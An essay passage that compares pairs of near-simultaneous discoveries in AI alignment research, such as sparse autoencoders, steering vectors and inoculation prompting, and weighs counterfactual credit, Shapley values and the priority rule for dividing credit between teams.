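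The penalty that Hill and Stein measured probably wouldn't be the same size in machine learning. A protein has one structure to find, whereas a machine learning team that comes second can change its experiments or emphasise a different use. It can also release a preprint within days, without waiting for a journal. Bikard's finding about company papers could well apply to pairs such as Anthropic's paper and Cunningham's, but he measured citations in patents, and researchers choosing which of two preprints to cite may behave differently.

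## What the cases share, and whether any discipline was necessary

To explain why so many people discovered energy conservation at about the same time, Kuhn asked what had prepared them for it. The table gives this background for the four alignment methods and the 2026 encryption result. For activation swapping, it compares only the two teams from April 2020, because most of the later teams built on earlier swapping papers.

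| Method | Teams | Time between them | Common precursor | Contact before publication | Training | How alike the methods were |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Cunningham and colleagues; Bricken and colleagues | A few weeks, autumn 2023 | Conjecture's report of December 2022 | Yes, on drafts | Neuroscience for Bricken, not established for the rest | Same kind of autoencoder, different model, layer and scale |
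| Steering vectors | Turner and colleagues; Li and colleagues | A few weeks, May to June 2023 | None beyond the general literature | None known | Not established | Same subtraction, different part of the model |
| Activation swapping | Vig and colleagues; Geiger, Richardson and Potts | Under a month, April 2020 | A 2019 survey and a 2001 paper by Pearl | None known | Not established | Same operation, different questions |
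| Inoculation prompting | Tan and colleagues; Wichers and colleagues | Same day, by agreement | Probably Betley's control experiment | Yes, late in the work | Not established | Almost the same recipe |
| Unclonable encryption | Ragavan; Ananth and Sahai | 3 hours 18 minutes | A talk, plus the same AI model | None known before submission | Cryptography for both teams | Almost the same scheme and proof |

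The two pairs with the most similar results, in the last two rows, each shared a specific source. The steering teams seem to have shared only the general literature, and their methods differ in most details. Five cases can't establish a pattern, but people who start from the same sources do tend to reach similar results. This makes it harder to use multiple discoveries to learn what a method required, because the argument needs two teams that found the same thing without getting it from the same source.

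### What the teams had in common

In three of the five cases, both teams built on recent work. Conjecture's report was nine months old when Cunningham and colleagues published. Betley's paper on emergent misalignment came out in February 2025, eight months before the two inoculation papers. The encryption teams heard the talk less than a month before they submitted. New work prompts several people to start on the same problem at the same time, which is part of the reason they finish close together.

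The table also understates how many teams were working on the same problem as the inoculation teams. Tan and colleagues list other ways to teach a model only some of the traits in its training data, and four of the papers they cite for this appeared between July and September 2025. One method rewrites the data with a language model, one adds data, and two change the model's activations during training. When this many teams work on one problem, two of them are quite likely to find the same solution.

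Outsiders also need a model they can work on. Reading and changing activations requires a copy of the model's weights, which companies don't provide if they offer only a chat window. Cunningham and colleagues used Pythia, and Li and colleagues used LLaMA, Alpaca and Vicuna, all released in 2023, the year of both papers. Li's paper appeared three months after Alpaca. But newly available models explain only some of the timing. Turner's team started with GPT-2-XL, which dates from 2019, and Anthropic built its own model. Inoculation prompting doesn't need access to activations, so Tan and colleagues could do much of their work on GPT-4.1, a closed model, through OpenAI's fine-tuning service.

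The mathematics was old, and the simplest version of it often worked best. Li and colleagues compared several directions for shifting LLaMA-7B's attention heads, scoring the answers on truthfulness and informativeness combined. The unmodified model scored 30.5%. A random direction gave 31.2%, a direction found without true or false labels gave 33.4%, and their trained probe's direction gave 34.8%. The direction found by subtracting one average from another gave 42.3%. Bricken and colleagues likewise preferred the autoencoder to stronger algorithms, and inoculation prompting needs no new mathematics.

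The cases also share people and a funder. Samuel Marks, who co-wrote the Wichers paper and commented on Tan's project, discussed the steering work with Li's team in 2023. Martin Wattenberg co-wrote the Harvard paper and commented on the Anthropic one. Chris Olah, who guided the Anthropic research, advised both steering teams. Turner later co-wrote Azarbal's paper on the reinforcement learning version of inoculation. Five of Wichers's co-authors went through MATS, as did Cunningham and one of Turner's co-authors. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, supported Huben and Tan's project as well as Meng's team.

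The alignment cases are therefore not independent of each other. If a habit of this community, such as a preference for simple linear methods, explains one, it probably helps explain the others. The activation swapping pair of 2020 is the exception, because neither team was working on alignment.

### When a second discovery refutes a claim of necessity

If a team with no training in a field discovers a method, then discovering it didn't require that training, even if many trained teams also found it. This holds only if the team found the same method, not just a related one, and had no help from anyone trained in the field, including advisers and people who commented on drafts. If the team built on earlier work by a trained person, its discovery shows only that the later steps didn't require the training.

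Shared training among discoverers doesn't prove that the training was necessary. Suppose a certain training has no effect on success and 90% of the teams working on a problem have it. Two independent discoverers will then both have it 81% of the time. The encryption case is similar. Nearly everyone who attacks an open problem in cryptography is a cryptographer, so two discoveries by cryptographers are no evidence about whether people from other fields could have made them. If only 10% of the teams had the training, both discoverers would have it 1% of the time by chance, and a pair of trained discoverers would be good evidence that it mattered.

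Even if a team with no training in a field discovers a method, the method may still have needed the field's ideas, because the team could have read about them. It is much harder to show that the team reached the method without those ideas. Citations don't settle the question, because a team may cite an idea that didn't lead to the discovery or know of one it doesn't cite.

The argument works best against claims that a particular community or theory was necessary. The first teams to publish on activation swapping were not doing alignment research, and Li's team found steering without shard theory.

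Claims about academic disciplines are harder to test, since we don't know most of the researchers' training and can't assume that an unknown background is irrelevant. Large teams also make poor counterexamples. If, for illustration, one machine learning researcher in ten had worked in neuroscience, a team of five, like Cunningham's, would have a 41% chance of including at least one of them. A team of 24, the number listed on Anthropic's paper, would have a 92% chance. The real share is probably higher among people who choose a method with roots in neuroscience than among machine learning researchers in general, so an average for the whole field wouldn't help much.

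### Testing the argument on sparse coding

The mathematics of sparse coding had long been part of machine learning, though its link to the visual cortex makes neuroscience look like the source of the idea. For the technique, Cunningham and colleagues cite Olshausen and Field alongside a 2006 paper on efficient sparse coding algorithms, which Honglak Lee, Andrew Ng and others presented at a machine learning conference. A machine learning student could have learned sparse coding from that paper without any interest in neuroscience.

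Language researchers had also tried several methods. Four teams decomposed word embeddings with sparse coding, dictionary learning or a sparse autoencoder. Bricken and colleagues mention a fifth team, Panigrahi's, which used Latent Dirichlet Allocation, a statistical method for finding the topics in a collection of documents. Even if neuroscience had never studied sparse coding, people looking for interpretable parts of a vector would still have had other tools.

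This weakens the claim that the discovery needed neuroscience's ideas but does not refute it. Lee and his co-authors may have got sparse coding from neuroscience, in which case a student who learned it from them would still depend on neuroscience indirectly. Settling this would require a history of sparse coding since the 1990s. Comparing the two 2023 teams can't settle it, because both learned from the same literature.

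The claim that the discovery needed a trained neuroscientist has not been refuted, but only because nobody has been able to test it. Every team on the main path from 2021 to 2023 included someone with neuroscience training (Olshausen or Bricken), had help from such a person, or started from work that involved one. We would expect this whether the training was necessary or neuroscientists just liked this approach more than other people did.

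The word embedding work may be the best place to look for a counterexample, since Subramanian's team used a sparse autoencoder for a similar purpose before any of these papers. If nobody on the team had worked in neuroscience or had help from someone who had, their work would show that applying sparse autoencoders to language didn't need a neuroscientist. However, the members' training is not established. They also worked on fixed word vectors, so someone could reply that applying the method to a transformer's activations was the hard step.

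### Testing it on causal mediation

There is a stronger initial case that activation swapping needed ideas from causal inference. Both April 2020 teams used such ideas. Vig's team drew on mediation analysis, and Geiger's drew on work that treats programs as causal models. That they reached the same operation from different parts of the field is better evidence of the field's importance than if both had copied the same formula.

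But researchers were already changing activations inside networks without any theory of causation. Turner and colleagues cite a 2019 paper by Paul Michel and co-authors on ablating attention heads, which means replacing a head's output with zero and seeing how the network's output changes. Swapping instead replaces the head's output with its output from another run. Giulianelli and others had gone further in 2018, when they used a probe to adjust activations. Somebody working along these lines could well have tried copying an activation next.

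The theory contributed more to what the teams measured. A researcher who only switches heads off learns that a head matters, but not whether it acts on the output directly or through other heads. Mediation analysis already defined that difference. Wang and colleagues later drew a similar distinction with path patching, but they knew Vig's paper and their own training is not established, so their work doesn't show that researchers could find the distinction independently without the training.

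Ideas from causal inference then spread to people who may never have studied it. When Cunningham and colleagues test whether features affect a model's predictions, they describe activation patching in passing as "a form of causal mediation analysis" and cite Vig. By 2023, a researcher could learn the technique from an interpretability paper without reading a book on causal inference. A team still needs these ideas to make a discovery like this, but over time it may need fewer trained people to bring them in.

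### Useful without being necessary

Training can speed up discovery without being necessary for it. In a hypothetical year, two teams with a certain training and ten without it work on similar problems, and each group makes one discovery. The untrained group's discovery shows that the training wasn't necessary. But the trained group made 0.5 discoveries per team and the untrained group made 0.1, so on these figures a trained team is five times as productive. A funder with money for one more team would care about that ratio, which can't be calculated from the counterexample alone.

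The ratio is also almost worthless as an estimate, because it rests on two discoveries. If a trained team is really r times as productive as an untrained one, the chance that any given discovery comes from a trained team is

2r / (2r + 10)

If training makes no difference, r is 1 and each discovery has a one in six chance of coming from a trained team. Both discoveries would then come from untrained teams 69% of the time (5/6 × 5/6). At least one would come from a trained team the other 31% of the time, so a success by a trained team would be unremarkable.

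One discovery from each group is consistent, at the usual 95% level, with any value of r between about 0.06 and 390. If r were 390, both discoveries would come from trained teams 97.5% of the time. If r were about 0.06, making trained teams roughly a sixteenth as productive, both would come from untrained teams 97.5% of the time. Based on this result, training could therefore be anything from a serious handicap to an enormous help.

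More discoveries would narrow the range. In the table, we assume that we watch the same twelve teams for longer and that discoveries keep occurring at the same rates.

| Years | Discoveries by the two trained teams | Discoveries by the ten untrained teams | Estimated ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 0.06 to 390 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 1.2 to 22 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 5 | 1.9 to 13 |

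With eight discoveries, four from each group, the interval would still include 1, so we couldn't rule out that training made no difference. We would need ten, and none of the alignment cases has close to that many. Pooling them wouldn't help much, because the discipline in question differs from case to case.

The calculation also assumes that we know how many teams tried, but we see only the teams that published. If thirty more untrained teams had worked on the problem and given up without telling anyone, the untrained rate would fall to 0.025 and the ratio would rise to 20. If instead three more trained teams had done so, the ratio would fall to 2.

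The comparison also depends on which teams we count. Training might make a team more likely to take up a problem without making it any better at solving it. Suppose the two trained teams came from a field of 40 laboratories and the ten untrained teams from a field of 4,000. One discovery per 40 laboratories is a hundred times the rate of one per 4,000, but the difference is only fivefold among the teams that tried. The smaller figure is the one to use when choosing between two teams already working on the problem. The larger one may be more useful for deciding which field to recruit from, but only if the recruits would choose their own problems. If the funder assigns the problem, an interest in it is no longer an advantage.

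### What a sample of multiple discoveries leaves out

The alignment cases are in this comparison because somebody noticed the overlap, which biases what they can show about researchers' training. A method that needed a rare combination of skills would seldom have two discoverers, so it would usually be missing from a list of multiples. A study of multiples will therefore tend to find that no discipline was necessary, whatever is true of methods in general. Whitty's point about mathematical proofs that only a few specialists could have written applies here too.

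Choosing cases for their contrast would be worse. Someone who wants counterexamples will look for methods with one trained discoverer and one untrained, so both groups will have the same number of discoveries in the sample. The estimated ratio is then the number of untrained teams divided by the number of trained ones. In the example with twelve teams, it would be 5 even if the training had no effect.

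Names also affect which overlaps people notice. The titles of the two inoculation papers make their overlap obvious, but a reader could easily have missed that Vig's and Geiger's teams had used the same operation. Alignment research may contain other pairs that nobody has connected because each team named its method differently.

It's also not always clear who counts as trained. Given his mixed education, Bricken could reasonably count as a neuroscientist, a biologist or a computer scientist. With only two discoverers, reclassifying one can reverse the conclusion. In team papers, the person with the relevant training may have had little to do with the discovery. Few statements of contributions are as detailed as the one in Anthropic's paper, which credits Bricken and names six other authors who ran early experiments with dictionary learning or autoencoders on small problems.

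### The argument that outside disciplines shaped the methods

Defenders of outside disciplines can point to how machine learning researchers had usually tried to make networks readable. Cunningham and colleagues observe that many earlier projects changed the network itself to make it sparser, by altering the attention mechanism, penalising neurons for being active, pruning neurons or replacing the function that neurons compute. With sparse coding, researchers can instead leave the network alone and decompose recordings of its activity. Neuroscientists have little choice but to work this way, because they can't retrain a brain to make it easier to read.

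Anthropic's experience fits that account. Its researchers spent a significant amount of time trying to build models without superposition, even training some in which only one neuron was active at a time, before they gave up on that approach. Dictionary learning, the method that worked, had a long history in neuroscience, and Bricken was its first advocate on the team. But the team had already listed it as an option in 2022, so at most his background may have helped them switch to it sooner.

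Causal inference gave Vig's team a precise question to ask about each neuron before they ran any experiments. It later gave Geiger's team a standard for when a simple explanation of a network is correct. Both help researchers judge results, and they could outlast any single technique. A team without that background might have made the same swaps without knowing what to conclude from them.

The history of steering suggests that skill and tools were not enough. Word vector arithmetic dates from 2013, the smile vector from 2016 and GPT-2 from 2019. From then on, anyone with a copy of the model could have subtracted the activations of one prompt from those of another. Yet the first known description of using this to steer a language model came in May 2023, from a team that had worked on shard theory and the maze experiments. The team's different way of thinking about AI systems seems to have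 made the experiment look worth trying.

### The argument that machine learning skill was enough

People who doubt that the disciplines mattered can argue that the teams used very little of them. Bricken and colleagues set aside the sophisticated algorithms that an expert in sparse coding would know and used a small network with a penalty, which is ordinary machine learning. The difference of averages that worked best for Li and colleagues is simpler still. Even the argument for the autoencoder came from within machine learning, since Bricken and colleagues reasoned that its structure resembles that of the layers it was meant to read.

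No outside discipline clearly influenced steering or inoculation prompting. The steering teams came from shard theory and probing, which are both ideas about neural networks. The inoculation teams borrowed a word from medicine, but their explanations concern how training changes a model's probabilities. Work on labelling training text with descriptions of its contents, such as Tomasz Korbak's 2023 paper on pretraining with human preferences, was a closer model than anything in biology. Tan and colleagues cite it as related work. Machine learning skill and the number of people thinking about the same problem almost fully explain the discovery of these two methods.

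The same explanation does not easily account for the four years between GPT-2's release and the first steering vectors made without optimisation. People often call a problem ripe because two teams have just solved it, then cite its ripeness to explain why they did. This is circular without separate evidence of ripeness, such as the date when the last necessary tool became available. By that test, steering was ripe in 2019. A plausible reason for the delay is that few people were studying the insides of language models then, and more were by 2023. But this makes the number of researchers the deciding factor, and nobody has counted them.

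Outside ideas probably shaped sparse autoencoders and the measurements that go with activation swapping, while steering and inoculation prompting seem to have needed only people who already worked on neural networks. We don't know how much time a trained outsider saved in either group, because we can't show for any of the five pairs that the slower team was both independent and without the training. The only estimate offered for these cases, Sharkey's, is of the effect of Conjecture's report, not of anyone's degree.

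## Dividing credit when someone else would have found the method

Sharkey guessed that Conjecture's report saved the field between 0.1 and 4 months. This is an estimate of counterfactual credit, which measures how much later or worse the results would have been without a contributor. By this standard, several of the alignment teams deserve little credit, because a rival was only weeks behind them. Two other methods, the Shapley value and the priority rule, divide credit quite differently.

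### Discoveries that were coming anyway

In *Leading The Parade*, AI alignment researcher John Wentworth compares many famous scientists to the person with the baton at the head of a marching band. The leader seems to be in charge, but if he turned down a side street, the band would probably carry on along the route without him. Wentworth's example is Isaac Newton, because Gottfried Leibniz developed calculus at about the same time and mathematicians would soon have had it anyway.

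Wentworth's counterexample is Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, the mathematics of storing and sending messages. Harry Nyquist and Ralph Hartley had laid the groundwork about 20 years earlier, and nobody else had got much further since. No new instrument, data or demand explains why the theory came when it did. Wentworth infers that without Shannon, the core ideas would probably have come decades later.

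He looks for two signs that a discovery was coming anyway. Either someone else made it at about the same time or earlier, or it followed soon after something that made it possible. These signs can conflict. Turner's and Li's teams published their steering methods within weeks of each other, which suggests that neither team sped up the discovery much. But the method had been within reach since GPT-2 came out four years earlier, so the two teams together may have sped it up a lot.

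Wentworth thinks most celebrated discoveries would have come fairly soon without their discoverers, and concludes that fame is a poor guide to impact. He presents this only as an impression from reading history. He would like someone to take a long list of discoveries, estimate how much later each would have come, and sort them, but he has never seen anyone do it. When he tried this with GPT-4, it labeled nearly every discovery inevitable and repeated the same generic argument about multiple discovery.

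He also assumes that when two people are close to a discovery, others must be close too, but very few people may be capable of making it. Nobody else published the theory of natural selection in the nearly 17 months between the Linnean Society reading and Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. But the idea was already public, so a third discoverer would have had little reason to publish it, and this is weak evidence that Darwin and Wallace were the only two.

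Singletons are no easier to establish. Shannon's paper may have stopped rivals who were about to publish, and Alan Turing had already done a small part of Shannon's work by measuring evidence on a logarithmic scale. Long neglect is clearer evidence that nobody else was close. Gregor Mendel published his laws of heredity in 1866, and other scientists did not rediscover them until 1900. But the neglect also means that his paper changed little in the meantime. Genetics might have started in 1900 even without him, so his counterfactual impact may have been small although he was decades ahead of everyone else.

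Scientists' own fears of being beaten are also an unreliable guide to whether someone else would have made a discovery. When Hill and Stein surveyed 822 structural biologists, respondents put the chance of a rival beating them between submission and publication at 27%, but the rate in the protein archive's records was 3%. The inventors of the transistor at Bell Labs worried that researchers at Purdue University would get there first, which suggests that the transistor was on its way, but they may have overestimated the risk too.

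### Credit as delay avoided

Wentworth thinks the real question is how many years later the discovery would otherwise have come. In the earlier example of twelve teams, the two trained teams together make one discovery a year, and the ten untrained teams together make another. If each group would find a particular method at that same rate, the combined rate is two a year and the average wait is 6 months. Without the trained teams, the rate falls to one a year and the average wait rises to 12 months.

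| Teams removed | Rate per year | Average wait | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 6 months | None |
| One untrained team | 1.9 | 6.3 months | 0.3 months |
| One trained team | 1.5 | 8 months | 2 months |
| Both trained teams | 1 | 12 months | 6 months |

The two trained teams together save six months, but removing just one would cause a delay of only two months, because the other can cover for it. Adding up their individual credit therefore gives four months, which understates what the group did.

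The six months are an average over all the ways the year could have gone, including those in which an untrained team found the method first and the trained teams saved no time. When a trained team is first, the average further wait for an untrained one is 12 months. A trained team is first half the time, so the overall average is six months.

The gap between two papers is a poor measure of this delay, because discoveries come at irregular times and a single gap gives little information about the average. Even if the untrained teams need a year on average, they will finish within a month of the trained team 8% of the time. A one-month gap is consistent, at the 95% level, with an average delay anywhere from eight days to more than three years.

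Fast publication also hides most of the longer gaps, as in the earlier example of two teams finishing within the same year. The second team's date may also depend on the first team. The inoculation prompting teams chose to have no gap. A team that hears of a rival may rush its paper out, which shortens the gap, or add experiments, which lengthens it. Hill and Stein found that biologists who were beaten after their first experiments but before depositing a structure took 1.4 years longer to get from experiments to deposit than those beaten after depositing. They used the time to solve more structures and describe the protein's function in more detail. Without the rival they might have published sooner, in which case the gap would overstate the delay.

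Even a correct estimate that the discovery saved a month might undervalue it. If later discoveries depend on this one, each of them arrives a month earlier too. Sparse autoencoders have had many successors, so the argument may apply to them. It fails if the successors were held up by something else, such as the need for larger models or more researchers.

### Two discoverers and the Shapley value

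Counterfactual credit gives an awkward result when either of two teams would have found the method alone. Leibniz would still have invented calculus without Newton, so Newton's counterfactual impact is zero, and by the same reasoning so is Leibniz's. Yet without either of them there might have been no calculus for some time, so their combined impact is large. Sempere (2019) uses this case in *Shapley values* to argue for another measure.

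The Shapley value, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, is each contributor's average added value over all the orders in which the contributors could have joined. With Newton and Leibniz there are two orders. Whoever joins first adds calculus and whoever joins second adds nothing, so each gets an average of one half. In general, contributor i gets

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

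Here n is the number of contributors, S is any group that leaves out i, |S| is the size of that group, and v(S) is what the group would achieve on its own. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the contributors in which the members of S, and no one else, come before i.

The calculation can also include a precursor, P, that both teams need. With P, either team, A or B, can finish. Team A makes a difference only when P has joined and B has not, so S contains only P and A's share is 1! × 1! / 3!, or one sixth. B's share is the same. P makes the difference in the other four of the six orders, so its share is two thirds. These would be the shares if the two sparse autoencoder teams of 2023 had both needed Conjecture's report.

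Sempere points out that only this formula meets four simple requirements. The shares must add up to the total, people who contribute equally must get equal shares, someone who never makes a difference must get nothing, and a person's share of two separate projects combined must equal the sum of their shares in each. Counterfactual credit fails the first requirement. Newton's and Leibniz's counterfactual impacts add up to zero, while each partner in a project that needs them both can claim all the credit.

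Both measures can also express credit in months saved. Suppose that team A publishes a method now, team B would have published it in a month, and the rest of the field would have needed 13 months. Together the two teams save the field 13 months. A's counterfactual credit is one month and B's is zero, so neither team gets credit for the other 12 months. The Shapley shares are seven months for A and six for B, but they depend heavily on when the rest of the field would have found the method, which nobody observes.

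The same approach works for blame. Sempere imagines ten people who each release a copy of a harmful AI model, where the first release does all the damage. Each can truthfully say that the others would have done it anyway, so each person's counterfactual harm is zero. The Shapley value assigns each person a tenth of the damage.

### Problems with Shapley shares

The shares can change greatly with small changes in what we believe about the past. Anthropic probably didn't need the Conjecture report, since its researchers had already listed dictionary learning as an option. If the Cunningham team needed the report and Anthropic did not, Anthropic's share rises from one sixth to two thirds, and the report's falls from two thirds to one sixth. The formula is exact, but this result depends on a guess about what Anthropic would have done in 2023 without the report.

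Shares also depend on who counts as one contributor. The Conjecture report had three authors. If the project needed all three and we count them separately, they get 30% each, or 90% together, instead of the two thirds the report gets as a single contributor. If the two later teams had merged, as the cryptographers did in 2026, they would have had one half between them instead of one third. Sempere acknowledges the problem with a vaccination example. A charity that sends reminders gets credit for 250,000 vaccinations if the government counts as one body, but about 45,000 if it counts as ten organisations that are all necessary.

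Another objection is that four of the six orders in the precursor example are impossible, because at least one team joins before the report it built on. If we count only the two possible orders, the report gets no credit, because it adds nothing until a team uses it, and A and B get half each. Defenders of the Shapley value answer that it averages over all orders so that credit won't depend on who happened to join when. This seems reasonable for donors to a joint project, who could have joined in any order, but it is less obviously right for research, where a team can't build on a report that doesn't exist yet.

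The Shapley value can credit people for work they never did. Sempere discusses a charity that promotes iodised salt, and supposes that another organisation would have taken its place if it hadn't existed. Each then gets half the credit, although the second organisation did nothing. Likewise, a team that dropped its project after reading a rival's preprint would get as much credit as the rival if it had been certain to succeed.

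### The priority rule

Scientists have mostly used a cruder method, the priority rule, which gives recognition to the first person to make a discovery and little or nothing to anyone who comes second. Romero (2017), in *Novelty vs. Replicability*, credits Merton (1957) with the first account of the rule's central role. A scientist can't sell a finding after publishing it, so Merton saw her peers' recognition that she found it as the only property right she keeps. The prospect of this recognition gives her a reason to make discoveries and share them.

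The philosopher Philip Kitcher defended this kind of reward because it spreads people across projects. Suppose ten scientists want a vaccine and there are two approaches, one with a 50% chance of success and one with a 30% chance, however many people work on each. If they care only about backing the likelier approach, all ten will choose the first, and the field has a 50% chance of a vaccine. If they want credit, and it is split equally among everyone working on a successful approach, some of them will do better on the less crowded one. With six on the first approach and four on the second, nobody gains by switching. If the two approaches succeed or fail independently, the field now has a 65% chance.

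Michael Strevens went further in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), arguing that rewarding only the first discoverer, however close the others were, is an especially good way to allocate effort. His argument assumes that only the first discovery benefits society. Because coming second earns no credit, scientists have more reason to join the approach most likely to get there first than they would if every success were rewarded.

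The rule gives the winner as much credit as if nobody else had been close. Applied strictly, it would give Ananth and Sahai all the credit for posting an afternoon before Ragavan on the preprint server that both encryption teams used. In *Winner take all science*, Dynomight makes a similar point about the structure of DNA, which Linus Pauling, Rosalind Franklin or someone else would soon have published if Watson and Crick had not. A Nobel prize can have at most three winners, so anyone just behind them gets far less credit.

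In practice the drop is usually smaller, as the protein races showed. The structural biologists Hill and Stein surveyed expected the loser to get 59% fewer citations than the winner, nearly three times the actual penalty. They may therefore race harder than the rewards justify.

Reputation also affected the split. A well-known laboratory that beat an obscure one received 65% of the citations, but an obscure laboratory that beat a well-known one received only 46%. Rubin and Schneider (2020), in *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery*, argue that the way news spreads through a scientific community affects who gets credit and can put some scientists at a disadvantage. An alignment paper from a large company may likewise reach more readers than one by independent researchers, whichever came first.

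Romero's own objection is that the first result may be wrong. The winner contributes everything only if the finding holds up, and reviewers do not rerun experiments. In one large project, only about 39% of published psychology findings replicated, and the company Amgen could reproduce only 11% of 53 landmark cancer studies. The researchers had still received credit for these findings. In a simulation in *Competition for priority harms the reliability of science, but reforms can help*, rewarding priority pushed researchers towards smaller samples over time, and higher rewards for second results weakened the effect. Some journals already consider a paper for a fixed period after a rival has published the same result.

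### What a second discovery adds

A second discovery is also a check on the first. In *Comparing Anthropic's Dictionary Learning to Ours*, Huben calls the overlap between the two sparse autoencoder teams' work "a form of replication". If, for example, 40% of first reports in a field are right, and an independent team would confirm 80% of the right ones and 5% of the wrong ones, then a second team's confirmation raises the chance that a result is right from 40% to about 91%. A third team's confirmation raises it to about 99%, so most of the gain comes from the second.

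This calculation assumes that the teams make mistakes independently. Romero warns that the original team and its replicators may share a badly calibrated instrument, and the two inoculation prompting teams ran a similar risk by using a common experimental design. The gain is also smaller when results are easy to check. Anyone can rerun a steering experiment on a public model, and a computer has checked the encryption proofs, so neither field needed an accidental second discovery to find out whether the result was right.

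A second team also helps because it rarely does exactly the same work. The two sparse autoencoder teams had studied different parts of the network, and Huben reports that one of his co-authors had also got the method to work on the output of attention layers. Readers could therefore see in the same autumn that the method did not depend on one part of the network. They could also compare tied with untied weights, though Huben admitted that the tests of interpretability were not yet precise enough to show which was better. Strevens's assumption that the second discovery adds nothing is wrong in cases like this, and a strict priority rule would give too little credit to the team that supplied the comparison.

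A second discovery can also bring a result to people who missed the first. The botanists who rediscovered Mendel's laws did more to start genetics than Mendel's own paper had done by then. Romero notes that a scientist who is better at spreading the news may get the credit for being first. This is unfair to the person who was first, but the person who gets others to use a result may well have the larger counterfactual impact. Subramani's team had steering vectors in 2022, but readers of the alignment forum took up Turner's post. Even if someone else would have found the method, it might not have spread there without that post.

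### Credit to a person, a team and a discipline

People who disagree about whether a second discovery reduces credit often have different audiences in mind. An employer wants to know what a candidate will do next. Ragavan's result is about as good a sign of his ability as it would have been if Ananth and Sahai had never worked on the problem, because their work had no effect on how he did his. Counterfactual credit would penalise him for other people's speed, which an employer has no reason to do. An employer should reconsider only if there is an overlap that casts doubt on how much he did himself, such as a shared AI model.

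The counterfactual is more useful to a funder deciding whether to keep supporting a team. The funder should ask how much later others would have produced the team's results. In the example of the twelve teams, that delay was two months for one trained team. The funder still has to judge the team's whole output, because a team that found one method a month before others may have been the only one to find another.

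How much credit a discipline deserves depends on whether we imagine removing its members or its ideas. Removing Bricken in 2023 might have delayed Anthropic by a few months or not at all. If neuroscience had never existed, sparse coding, or at least its best-known application, might not have existed either, and nobody knows how long machine learning would have taken to develop it alone. So a discipline can deserve a lot of credit even if the member who took the last step deserves little.

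Whether a funder should recruit more neuroscientists depends on what the next one would add, which neither figure measures. In the example, a third trained team would raise the field's rate from 2 to 2.5 discoveries a year and shorten the average wait from 6 months to 4.8. The relevant number is that 1.2-month reduction, not the 6 months that the first two teams save together.

### Choosing a research problem

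The measures also lead to different choices about what to work on. Suppose method X is worth 3 units to the field, and a rival team is certain to finish it at about the same time as you would. Method Y is worth 1 unit, and nobody else is working on it.

| Measure | Your credit for X | Your credit for Y |
|---|---|---|
| Priority | 1.5 on average, from an even chance of being first | 1 |
| Shapley value | 1.5 | 1 |
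| Counterfactual credit | About 0 | 1 |
| Total value to the field | 3 | 4 |

Only counterfactual credit favours working on Y, which is better for the field. This is a problem for Sempere's informal proof that if people each maximise their Shapley value for the money they spend, they will also maximise total value. If both teams in the example maximise their Shapley value this way, both will stay on X and nobody will work on Y.

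Counterfactual credit can lead to bad choices when a project needs every contributor. In another of Sempere's examples, two donors with $1,000 each can jointly fund a project worth 15 units, or each fund a separate project worth 10. Each donor is necessary to the joint project and can claim all 15 units, so both choose it, and the world gets 15 units instead of 20. Under Shapley values, each would get only 7.5 units of credit for the joint project, so both would correctly choose the separate ones. But if one donor has already paid for her half of the joint project and can't get the money back, the other should join her, because his $1,000 adds 15 units there and only 10 elsewhere. A simple Shapley calculation would still credit him with 7.5 units for joining, so he would wrongly fund the separate project. One solution is to treat commitments that nobody can change as fixed, and to share credit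 only among people whose decisions are still open.

*Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* defends the Shapley value for a world in which most people share broadly similar goals without formally cooperating. In such a world, people can easily overcount or undercount their own contribution if each treats everyone else's behaviour as fixed. In research, if two teams working on the same method each notice that the other makes them redundant, both may switch to a less valuable one, and the field loses the better method. They could avoid this by telling each other their plans early, but the priority rule gives them a reason not to.

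The priority rule also draws people into crowded problems. A third trained team joining the twelve would have a one in five chance of being first, and so of getting all the credit, but it would bring the discovery forward by only 1.2 months on average. Most of its expected credit would come from teams that would otherwise have won. Joining may still be sensible for a newcomer who wants a career, but one who wants alignment methods to arrive sooner would do better to look for problems with few people working on them and ask why there are so few, since the problem may be too hard or not worth solving.

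This matters more when teams share an AI model. If any team can ask the model a well-known question and get similar answers, asking it first saves the field very little time. When people choose the question and the model does most of the remaining work, as in the encryption case, a researcher can probably speed up the field more by asking a question others haven't thought of than by getting to a well-known open problem sooner.
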